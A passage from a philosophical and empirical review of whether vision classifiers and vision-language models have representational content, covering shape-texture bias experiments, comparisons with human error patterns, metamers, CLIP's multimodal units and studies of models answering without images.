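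Buckner proposes three ways to tell the cases apart. Researchers can find out which design choices produce a feature, check whether it appears under many different methods, and test whether intervening on it gives them control over the thing they are studying. Later experiments provide some of this evidence. Ilyas and colleagues found that five different architectures could learn from pictures altered to fool a sixth network, a ResNet-50, so the patterns don't depend on one design. Li and colleagues found that the patterns mostly fail under other training methods, which makes them more likely to be an artefact of training on labels. Adversarial bugs fail even the easiest version of the second test. The third test is hard to apply to photographs, because editing a picture, whether by adding the pattern or painting it green, changes the label without changing any actual frog.

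Even if the evidence clearly showed that a unit responded to an artefact, the unit could still represent the frogs that reliably lead to that artefact, just as a person can use a lens flare to work out where the sun was. The unit could not represent a pattern on the frogs, since they would have none.

### Ecological information

The accounts above allow a network to use any correlation. Faries and Raja, in *Black Boxes and Theory Deserts*, want a theory that settles in advance which structure in the input matters. They write about networks as models of the brain. They argue that these networks are obscure because researchers habitually look for computations and representations, and that this approach puts almost no limit on what a network could be representing. They would replace representation with ecological information, a concept from James and Eleanor Gibson's psychology. Ecological information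 consists of patterns in light, sound or other energy that stay the same while much else varies, and that specify something about the environment.

When a person walks forward, for instance, the whole visual scene streams outwards from the point they are heading for, whatever colours and shapes it contains. Another such pattern is tau. If an approaching object fills an angle θ of the visual field, then

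τ = θ / (rate at which θ grows)

is approximately the time left before contact, provided the speed is constant. A ball that fills 2 degrees and grows by half a degree per second will arrive in about 4 seconds. The calculation doesn't require the ball's size, distance or speed.

Faries and Raja would train a network on data chosen so that tau is the information relevant to the task. They predict that the network's overall activity will then be coupled to tau, as some studies have reported for brains. Someone who thinks the network represents the time to contact could predict the same thing. The two accounts make different predictions only if the content-based one includes intermediate steps, such as estimating distance and speed and then dividing one by the other. If the network follows those steps, an experimenter should be able to disturb the distance estimate alone and shift the answer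 predictably. That result would count against Faries and Raja, who expect the network to need only tau. If the answer didn't shift as predicted, that would be evidence against those particular steps, but "time to contact" could still be the content of the network's activity as a whole.

The proposal also seems hard to apply to image classifiers. A single photograph has no optic flow, so it contains no tau. Faries and Raja cite a 2021 proof that two invariants of moving images suffice to pick out objects and track them, but they name no invariant that specifies a zebra in a still picture. Most of what classifiers rely on seems to make an object more likely without specifying it, as grass does for a dog.

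The results of Ilyas and colleagues also cast doubt on Faries and Raja's advice about data. Faries and Raja think that with the right training set, researchers can be sure the network deals with only one variable. But a training set can contain predictive patterns that its makers never noticed. Faries and Raja reply that if a network is a model of a brain, and brains detect ecological information, then the network must detect it too. This assumes the network is a good model, and an unnoticed cue would put that in doubt. Faries and Raja accept that their approach doesn't yet explain how a network detects the information, and that whether the approach succeeds is an empirical question.

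### Why this picture got this label

A network's training explains its tendencies well, such as why networks trained on Waterbirds often mislabel waterbirds on land. It also lets us predict what would probably change if someone balanced the backgrounds. Training can likewise explain why a network tends to rely on texture, if texture predicts the labels in the training set.

Salmon's model has more trouble explaining a single label. If a network labels a picture of a cat outdoors "dog", the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "dog" and 0.2 to "cat", and it would assign the same probabilities if the network had answered "cat". Dividing the pictures more finely doesn't help, because the weights completely determine the network's output. The coarsest homogeneous partition therefore puts all the pictures that the network labels "dog" in one group and the rest in another, so saying that this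 picture belongs to the first group just repeats its label.

An experimenter can often explain an individual label better by altering the picture. If replacing the lawn with a carpet changes the label to "cat", the original label depended on the lawn. This explains the label by a cause in the picture, without interpreting any of the model's internal states. It works best when people can identify and replace the relevant cause.

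Adversarial bugs are the hardest case for the recipe to explain. One network mislabels a picture that others label correctly, although they all have the same architecture, objective, learning rule and data, so the recipe cannot explain the difference. Adding the random starting weights and the order of the training pictures to the recipe would determine the final weights. But getting from that longer recipe to the label would require running the training and then the trained network, so the explanation would no longer be short like Lillicrap and Kording's. Researchers can instead compare the networks' weights and their activations on the picture, as they do when tracing circuits. This requires looking inside the networks, but the resulting explanation can still be purely causal.

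## What tests against human observers show

We normally describe people, not networks, as recognising a camel by its shape, and the description creates expectations. A person who does this can usually identify a camel made of glass, drawn in outline or filled in with solid black. The same person will struggle if someone cuts up the figure and rearranges the pieces, and will confuse camels mainly with things shaped like them. A network could label ordinary photographs as well as a person does and still meet none of these expectations. The description would then lead us to predict the wrong labels for new pictures, whatever our view of representational content. To justify applying it to a network, researchers have to show that the same changes to a picture affect how people and the network label it, and that both make similar mistakes.

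### Whole shapes and pieces of outline

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, ran five experiments on AlexNet and VGG-19, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the first, they filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. People named the shapes easily in pilot tests. VGG-19 ranked the label for the shape 209th out of 1,000 on average. Its top label matched the shape for 5 pictures, the surface for 4 and neither for 31, although a later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the result as classification by texture.

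Neither network's top label was right for any of 20 glass figurines or 40 outline drawings. VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". It did better with 40 plain black silhouettes, placing the right label in its top five for 20 of them, so it must have been using some information about shape.

Baker and colleagues suspected that VGG-19 used pieces of the outline, such as the claw of a hammer, but not how the pieces fit together. To test this, they made two altered versions of six silhouettes that the network had classified correctly. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. In the other they gave the silhouette a sawtooth edge, which kept the overall shape but disrupted the local curves. Ten people saw each set, with each picture shown for one second.

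| Alteration | VGG-19: right label in top five | People: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% |

The description "it recognises the shape" predicts the human results but not the network's. The test replaced it with a better description of the network, "it responds to short pieces of contour". Six pictures and one network are not much evidence for the paper's stronger claim that such networks do not represent global shape at all. Baker and colleagues themselves warn of a "latency problem", in which a network may hold usable information about shape that other cues normally outweigh.

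### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used more natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflicted. They made these with a program that repaints one photograph in the style of another. One picture combined the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. The network ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%.

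The main experiment used 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then clicked on a category. Geirhos and colleagues calculated

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. People's shape bias was 95.9%. For the four networks it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

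Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surfaces no longer predicted the labels. A new ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the bias towards texture. Training on ordinary ImageNet does little to discourage that bias, since a network that could combine information only within windows of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary pictures. When they trained and tested the same design on repainted pictures, the figure was 10%.

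### Objections to the texture reading

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that this design favoured the result. The program spreads the elephant's skin over the background as well as the cat, which gives the network more evidence for "elephant" than for "cat". The "texture" also includes colour and bits of contour. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues add that when cues conflict, a network may follow the more conspicuous one rather than the one it depends on in ordinary photographs.

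To measure dependence on each cue, they weakened the cues one at a time in 800 photographs. They cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, smoothed away fine surface detail, or removed the colour. Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid | Surface smoothed | Colour removed |
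|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The finer shuffle, which breaks up local shape, did by far the most damage to the basic ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, which agrees with the silhouette experiments. But the finer shuffle was also a stronger treatment than smoothing. By the researchers' measurements, it left only about 18% of the shape in a picture, while smoothing left about 52% of the texture. They acknowledge that shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet. And smoothing hurt the basic ResNet-50 slightly more than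 the coarser shuffle did. The results make a strong texture bias less likely, but they don't show that texture matters little.

People recognised only 28% of the rearranged silhouettes, but they kept 96.5% of their accuracy on photographs shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid. This complicates the usual contrast between people and models, because people can also recognise objects without much of the overall shape when colour and surface detail are available.

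*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the shape-bias ratio because it ignores how often a network gives neither the shape label nor the texture label. A network that gives the shape label for 8% of pictures and the texture label for 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 labels, they gave the shape label for about 4% of the repainted pictures, the texture label for about 21%, and some other label for the rest.

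Kim and colleagues built a new collection of 6,000 pictures, each showing either a clear shape or a clear texture. A picture scores 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking, so a correct label in second place scores 1/2. The average scores for the two kinds of picture give

texture preference = T / (S + T),

where S is the average for shapes and T the average for textures. For a ResNet-50 with basic training this was 0.49, or almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the repainted pictures. Since each picture contains only one cue, the new score shows how well the network can use each cue alone. It can't show which would win if both were present and disagreed, which was the original question.

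### Where current models stand

Newer models use shape more than older ones do. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in OpenCLIP and in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, networks trained with help from language relied more on shape than networks trained without it when tested on small pictures with conflicting shapes and textures.

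Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) devised a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that depict one thing in one arrangement and something else in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. Both pictures contain exactly the same patches, so a network that only adds up local evidence has little basis for labelling them differently. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

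| Model | Pairs with both pictures right |
|---|---|
| Networks restricted to small windows | 1.4 to 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 models came close to human scores. The two models labelled ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and almost equal ImageNet accuracy (about 76% and 75%), so the large difference between them can't be predicted from that accuracy. Training on repainted pictures, which greatly raises shape bias, hardly affected this score.

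Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in DINOv2 by preventing image patches from drawing on any patch more than one or two steps away. In the middle layers this sharply reduced the score, whereas blocking the nearby patches made little difference. "It recognises the overall shape" is therefore a fair summary of how some current models behave, at least on these pictures, but the results don't support saying the same of VGG-19. There is also a causal account of why the summary fits the models it does.

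### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Two systems can be equally accurate and fail on different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their failures coincide, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If A is right on a share p_A of the pictures and B on a share p_B, and their errors are independent, both will be right or both wrong on a share

p_exp = p_A × p_B + (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B).

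If p_obs is the share on which this actually happens, then

error consistency = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp).

If a person and a network are each right on 80% of the pictures, p_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they are both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Error consistency is 1 when two systems fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when their errors are independent.

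Clear pictures produce too few errors to compare, so researchers distort them. But nobody can say in advance how much blur is as severe as a given amount of noise. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, put all distortions on one scale by their effect on people:

Δ = (l_d − l_u) / s_u.

Here l_d and l_u are the averages of people's accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, after each accuracy a is converted to ln(a / (1 − a)), and s_u is the spread of the values for undistorted pictures. Sorting the distortions by Δ gave four levels of difficulty. Xu and colleagues left out the hardest level, where people were guessing, and compared 31 models with people at the moderate and severe levels. They combined error consistency with a second measure of whether two systems that are both wrong give the same wrong label.

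Models trained on images with text were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did at moderate difficulty but less at severe difficulty, where their error consistency fell almost to zero for strong blur and noise. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

Networks and people can make similar errors, or have similar confusion matrices, while using different cues, because shape and texture usually go together in photographs. Xu and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation for the good result for convolutional networks at moderate difficulty, and the collapse at the severe level is consistent with it. Both measures use only a network's output labels and the correct labels, so neither requires interpreting its internal states.

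### Images synthesised to expose differences

Researchers can also search for disagreement directly. Jenelle Feather and colleagues did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. To make one for a network, the researchers chose a photograph x and a layer, and recorded the layer's activations h(x). Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels of a second picture x′ to minimise

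|h(x′) − h(x)|².

Once the activations match closely, the later layers receive almost the same input from both pictures and so give the same label. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but often could not recognise those made from late layers, many of which looked like noise. Training networks to resist adversarial examples made the metamers more recognisable, though people still did not recognise them as well as the networks did.

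Metamers are another case of the disjunction problem. If a photograph of a cat and a patch of noise produce the same late activations, either the network misrepresents the noise as a cat, or the activations represent something the two pictures have in common rather than "cat".

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for pictures on which two networks disagree. They used four classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. For each pair, an evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of an image generator to minimise

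−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x),

where f(A | x) is the probability that one classifier gives to label A for the picture x, and g(B | x) is the probability that the other gives to label B. The total is low only if one classifier is confident that the picture shows, say, a lion while the other is confident that it shows a race car. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of labels and three pictures for each combination gave 1,008 pictures. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

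Each classifier predicted individual people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on the pictures targeting it. The majority judgment of the other people who saw the picture predicted the same choices 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better than chance even when all ten people agreed.

The average over all four classifiers had to be about 50% by design, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed and each human answer matched exactly one of them. The informative result is that none of the four did better than the rest. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that shared people's category boundaries scored about 86 to 88% even on pictures aimed at it.

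Classifiers that played no part in making the pictures give a better idea of the general gap between classifiers and people. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgments on average, while people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Classifiers that were more robust did not agree with people more often. The original four also agreed with people more often, on 64.6 to 72.0% of judgments, when the pictures were aimed at the others, so much of the disagreement was specific to the targeted classifier. Reznik and colleagues see the same pattern in the metamers, since how well people recognised one model's metamers closely tracked how well other models recognised them.

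People may have similar blind spots, but nobody can run thousands of search steps against one person's visual system to find them. The comparison therefore relies on a test that has been run only on networks.

### Constancy

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge, a philosopher of perception, proposes a criterion for the states that produce a model's labels by distinguishing perception from sensory registration. A state registers something if it reliably varies with that thing in a way useful to the organism, as when a plant turns towards the light. Burge thinks that causes and biological functions fully explain such responses, and that calling the state accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation. Perception also requires constancies, which are capacities to represent a thing's property as the same while the stimulation from the thing changes.

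People can usually tell white paper in shade from a grey card in sunlight, for example, even when both send the same amount of light to the eye. That amount is the light falling on the surface multiplied by the share it reflects, so white paper that reflects 80% of 100 units sends 80 units, as does a grey card that reflects 20% of 400. People can judge the lightness of each surface because they use the rest of the scene to separate the surface from the lighting.

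The first unit of the zebra network cannot do this. If the light on its patch doubles, the brightness of the two outer columns rises from 1 and 9 to 2 and 18, and the unit's activation rises from 24 to 48, even though the stripe is the same. By Burge's criterion, the unit only registers light, so it would be a mistake to ask whether it misrepresented the shaded horse.

The whole network outputting "zebra" in both lights wouldn't be enough to show constancy. A program could cancel the doubling by dividing every pixel by the picture's average brightness, but that would also give a snowfield and a heap of coal the same average brightness, so it wouldn't separate surfaces from lighting.

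The silhouette experiments roughly test shape constancy. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 9 when Baker and colleagues coloured the same figures red and 7 when they made them white on black. Its guesses for a red cannon included "fire engine". People recognise such figures whatever their colour. Other networks have done better on constancies they were trained for. In 2022 Alban Flachot and colleagues trained networks to identify the surface colours of rendered objects under many different lights. The networks remained largely accurate under new lights, but became less accurate as the researchers removed cues from the surrounding scene.

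Constancies would help a realist with a problem for defining content by covariation, which is that an activation that seems to represent snow may turn out to represent only patterns of pixels. If the activation follows the surface while the pixel values change with the lighting, no single pattern of brightness is a good candidate for its content. Someone who rejects content can describe the same fact in causal terms. Burge's criterion is still useful to both sides, because experimenters can test for it and it identifies states that could reasonably be described as accurate or inaccurate.

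### Objects that go out of sight

In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021), Benjamin Peters and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describe what human vision does besides labelling. It divides a scene into separate objects, fills in their hidden parts, and keeps track of them after they disappear from view. Someone who watches a ball roll behind a sofa expects it to come out at the other end. Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that this frees human perception from the current input, whereas the usual recognition networks still depend on it.

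By design, an ordinary image classifier processes one picture at a time and carries nothing over to the next. If the first picture shows a ball and the second shows only a sofa, no activation for the second picture can depend on the ball. The network therefore can't meet the condition, in theories of structural resemblance, that a representation can guide a system while decoupled from its target.

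Older networks show little sign of separating objects from their surroundings. Baker and colleagues noticed that VGG-19 often gave outline drawings labels such as "hook" and "safety pin", as though the line were the object itself rather than its border. People see a closed line as the border of the thing it encloses. Baker and colleagues suggest that these networks treat an object's border like any other edge.

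Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported in 2025 on a network trained to predict its own activations for hidden parts of videos, rather than the pixels. Its prediction errors were larger when an object vanished behind a screen than when the object reappeared as it should. This is evidence that some vision models carry information about objects that are out of sight. The evidence does not extend to networks that label single photographs, and a larger prediction error does not by itself amount to surprise.

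### Classifiers as models of human vision

Many vision scientists use classifiers as models of how people see. If the models are good, there is more reason to describe classifiers in the vocabulary of human perception. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, criticizes this use of classifiers. Supporters usually cite the networks' accuracy in labeling photographs and their ability to predict people's errors and brain activity better than rival models do. Bowers and colleagues reply that many properties vary together in the pictures used for these comparisons, so a network can predict human responses well while relying on different properties than people do. They want experiments that change one property at a time to test a hypothesis, and they argue that networks explain almost none of the findings psychologists have made this way.

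Tal Golan and colleagues answered that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis. On this view, the failure of VGG-19 on sawtooth silhouettes counts against VGG-19 and is a reason to change the architecture, the training data or the objective. James DiCarlo and colleagues stressed that a theory of vision must be able to take an actual image as input, which many psychological theories cannot, and called for a common scheme for evaluating models. Felix Wichmann and Robert Geirhos took a middle position in a review of the same year, arguing that networks are promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition.

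The later evidence supports part of each side. Models with different training overcame the failure with overall shape, as Golan and colleagues would expect. But the discovery came from experiments of the kind Bowers and colleagues recommend, in which researchers kept the patches the same and changed only their arrangement. The success of representational vocabulary is also not evidence for every claim made with it. Researchers have to test each network's similarity to people separately, and the 17 robust classifiers that nobody had targeted still fell well short.

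### What a mismatch implies

When VGG-19 applies the label "camel" to an image of a camel with its parts rearranged, one might conclude that the model's internal states represent nothing, that they represent something different from what ours do, or that "shape" is a poor name for what they represent.

The mismatch alone doesn't support the conclusion that the network's states lack content, because none of the theories of content discussed earlier requires a system to sort things as people do. It does remove the argument by analogy that the network must have states like ours because it behaves like us. A sceptic still needs a separate argument, such as Ramsey's comparison with a firing pin or Burge's demand for constancies.

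The silhouette results fit well if a state in VGG-19 instead represents a certain combination of curves. That state was then accurate for the rearranged camel, just as a state that represents snow was accurate for the husky. But we can predict the failure with sawtooth edges equally well by saying only that the state responds to these curves.

Some of the dispute over texture comes from poorly chosen terms. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues object that such textures contain local shape. A network that responds to the necks of small bottles could therefore be described as either biased towards texture or reliant on local shape, with no difference in its activations. Experimenters can avoid the problem by saying exactly what they changed in the picture.

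A mismatch can also come from the way researchers compare a network with people. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, give the example of choosing the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer beside them, people chose the canoe. By a fixed measure of similarity between the model's activations, the two vehicles were the closest pair and the dog was the odd one out. Born and colleagues then adjusted the weight of each direction in activation space according to the accompanying picture, which improved predictions of people's choices by up to 15%. They did not alter the image models, so the activations already contained information that the fixed measure did not capture.

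## Seeing, believing and hallucinating in models that combine images and language

An image classifier returns a label, whereas a vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and returns sentences. These sentences often describe what is "visible" in the picture, but models can also write such descriptions when they have received no picture, so the descriptions don't by themselves show that a model sees anything. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about pictures without attaching any pictures. One question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time.

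Fluent descriptions are therefore weak evidence that a model sees anything. But language might help realists about content by making the contents of a model's internal states more definite. Nothing inside the wolf classifier connected its unit to a word, which made it hard to choose between "wolf" and "snow" as the content of that unit. Models that combine images and language do connect internal states to words.

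### How CLIP compares pictures with words

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that a picture would match its own caption better than other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes one text for each label, such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP selects the text with the highest score. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, give a simplified formula for the score, which ignores where things are in the picture:

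score = (x · Wt) / (|x| |t|).

Here x is the list of activations in the next-to-last layer of the image network, t is the text's vector, W is a learned matrix, and |x| and |t| are the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose that x is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and that W leaves vectors unchanged. If the vector for "a photo of a zebra" is (0.6, 0.8) and the one for "a photo of a horse" is (0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, then

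zebra: (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 1.00

horse: (3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.96

and CLIP labels the picture a zebra.

CLIP takes the words for the labels as input, whereas those words played no part in the zebra network's sums. CLIP uses the text to compute the product Wt, which is a set of weights for the image activations, so a user can make a new classifier by typing new labels.

### Units that respond to a picture and a name

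In 2005, neuroscientists reported human neurons that each responded to a particular person. One responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP's image network. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and images of the word "spider". They also found a unit for Donald Trump in every CLIP model they examined. They labelled about 650 pictures by hand to study one of these Trump units. More than 90% of the pictures that activated it most strongly were related to Trump. Pictures of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly.

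Such units help with one difficulty in deciding what a unit represents. It was hard to rule out that the snow unit represented a pattern of pixels rather than snow, because some pattern always came between the snow and the activation. A photograph of Spider-Man, a drawing and a printed word share hardly any pattern of brightness, so no single pattern is a good candidate for what the Spider-Man unit represents.

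But there are now more candidates of other kinds, including the character, spiders, the word "spider" and everything people associate with these. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* warns that the term "concept neurons" could make people overinterpret the units, and compares the units to topics instead. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a finance unit that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". It also reports that CLIP often recognises photographs of San Francisco, though the researchers found no unit for the city.

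CLIP provides a way to rank the candidates, because Goh and colleagues could search for the text that best matched a given unit. If CLIP had a unit like the one in the wolf classifier, we could check whether "snow" or "wolf" matched it better. The result would depend on the model rather than on anyone's interests. But it would measure how strongly the unit and the text are associated, and a unit can be associated with a text without being about what the text describes.

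Words printed on an image can change how CLIP classifies it. When Goh and colleagues printed "pizza" eight times on a photograph that CLIP had classified as a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. In a test on 1,000 photographs, printing "trash" changed the label to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and printing "shark" changed it to "great white shark" 62.2% of the time. Żukowska and colleagues later traced circuits behind such attacks in OpenCLIP.

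A unit that responds to the word "pizza" misrepresents the chihuahua if its content is pizza, but not if its content is "pizza or the word for it". This is the disjunction problem again, and connecting the unit to a word has made it worse, because the word now activates the unit too. People can tell a word from what it names, but it takes effort. In the Stroop test, they are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the colour of a word such as "green" printed in red. CLIP can't take longer over a harder picture, and its error rate on these pictures was very high.

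Later work both extended and limited the finding. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found that language models trained only on text contain units that respond to particular things in pictures. Altering these units could remove the corresponding concept from a caption. But Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* that models recalled facts about something only about half as well when they had to identify it from a picture as when the question named it.

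### How a language model receives a picture

CLIP can only score texts that a user supplies. To build a model that writes its own answers, designers usually connect an image network, called the vision encoder, to a language model, which repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Its encoder, a vision transformer, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patch vectors of 1,280 numbers each. A small network merges each block of four patches into one vector of 2,048 numbers, the length this language model uses for words. The resulting 64 vectors, called image tokens, enter the language model in one sequence with the question's tokens.

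This design doesn't force the language model to rely on the image tokens. The question may make one answer much more likely than the others, and training rewards the right answer however the model arrives at it.

### Questions asked without the picture

Asadi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with and without their pictures. The table gives two models' percentage accuracy on questions about microscopy (MicroVQA), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and university subjects (MMMU-Pro). The figures for tests without pictures come from the number of questions each model answered correctly.

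| Benchmark | GPT-5.1, with | GPT-5.1, without | Gemini 3 Pro, with | Gemini 3 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 32.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5 | 43.9 | 77.8 | 37.9 |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0 | 47.9 | 81.0 | 44.6 |

Guessing would give about 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on the third, so the models were getting help from the text. Asadi and colleagues report that four models tested on six benchmarks kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the pictures. The share calculated from the table is lower, between 47 and 71%. This measure also counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 80% with pictures and guessed without them would still keep more than 60% of its accuracy.

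*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), a newer study, compared its results directly with chance. It gave five models, including GPT-5.5, 4,751 questions with and without pictures. Without the picture, at least one model was right on 46.1% of the questions. For multiple-choice questions the figure was 61.0%, below the 69.9% expected if five models guessed independently. The open-ended questions are more informative because a model can't get them right by picking from a list, and at least one model was right on 17.5% of them without the picture.

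How much the picture helps varies widely between models and tasks. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49 to 60% without the picture and 57 to 94% with it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that removing the pictures hardly changed scores on some tasks but lowered them by up to 60 percentage points on others.

Models can answer without a picture, but changing their internal states gives more direct evidence that they use one when they have it. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, cut off a model's access to the image while it was writing an answer, but kept everything it had already computed. Accuracy fell if they did this before the model had stated the property in question. When they replaced the states that came from the image with states from a different image, the answers shifted towards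 what the other image showed.

### Information that the answer leaves out

Models also fail on simple visual tasks even when they are given the picture. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 questions that require very little knowledge, such as which of several tangled lines leads to a given point. Adults answered 94.1% correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, answered 49.7% correctly. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since that test in January 2026, so the gap may have narrowed. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) describes similar tasks from an older benchmark, BlindTest: counting the points where two lines cross, naming a circled letter, judging whether circles overlap and following a coloured path.

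Several studies found that the necessary details were still present after encoding, so a loss of detail in the encoder may not explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues showed models two flat, dot-covered surfaces that met at an angle, then asked how steeply the surfaces slanted. The answers clustered on a few values, such as 0° and 45°, whatever the real slant was. Yet a simple linear probe on the image tokens accounted for 83 to 89% of the variation in slant in three models. The researchers also trained one model on 2,000 labelled examples, and its average error fell from 48.3° to 4.7°.

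In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such gaps are larger for things without names. They marked a point in one picture and asked models which of four points in a second picture corresponded to it. Some points were on parts with familiar names, such as a bicycle pedal, and others were on parts without familiar names, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. In another test, the models had to match familiar shapes or randomly generated squiggles. The researchers also answered each question directly from the model's internal vectors, by choosing the candidate whose vectors were most similar to those of the marked item. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

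| Item to match | Model's best answers | Comparison of its internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with names | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Parts without names | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 86.1 |

Asking the model to reason in words before answering lowered its score on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because it compared inaccurate descriptions of them. Shahgir and colleagues also translated the vectors for a picture of a star into the nearest word at each layer of another model, Gemma3-12B. They got unrelated words in the early layers, then "triangle" and "pointed", and finally "star".

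Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles improved matching considerably. This is the best evidence in these studies that words affect what a model does with its visual states. It doesn't show that the states had no definite content before the models learned the names, because the vectors already distinguished most of the squiggles. Training the models on the matching task itself improved matching even more, although it made the states less word-like.

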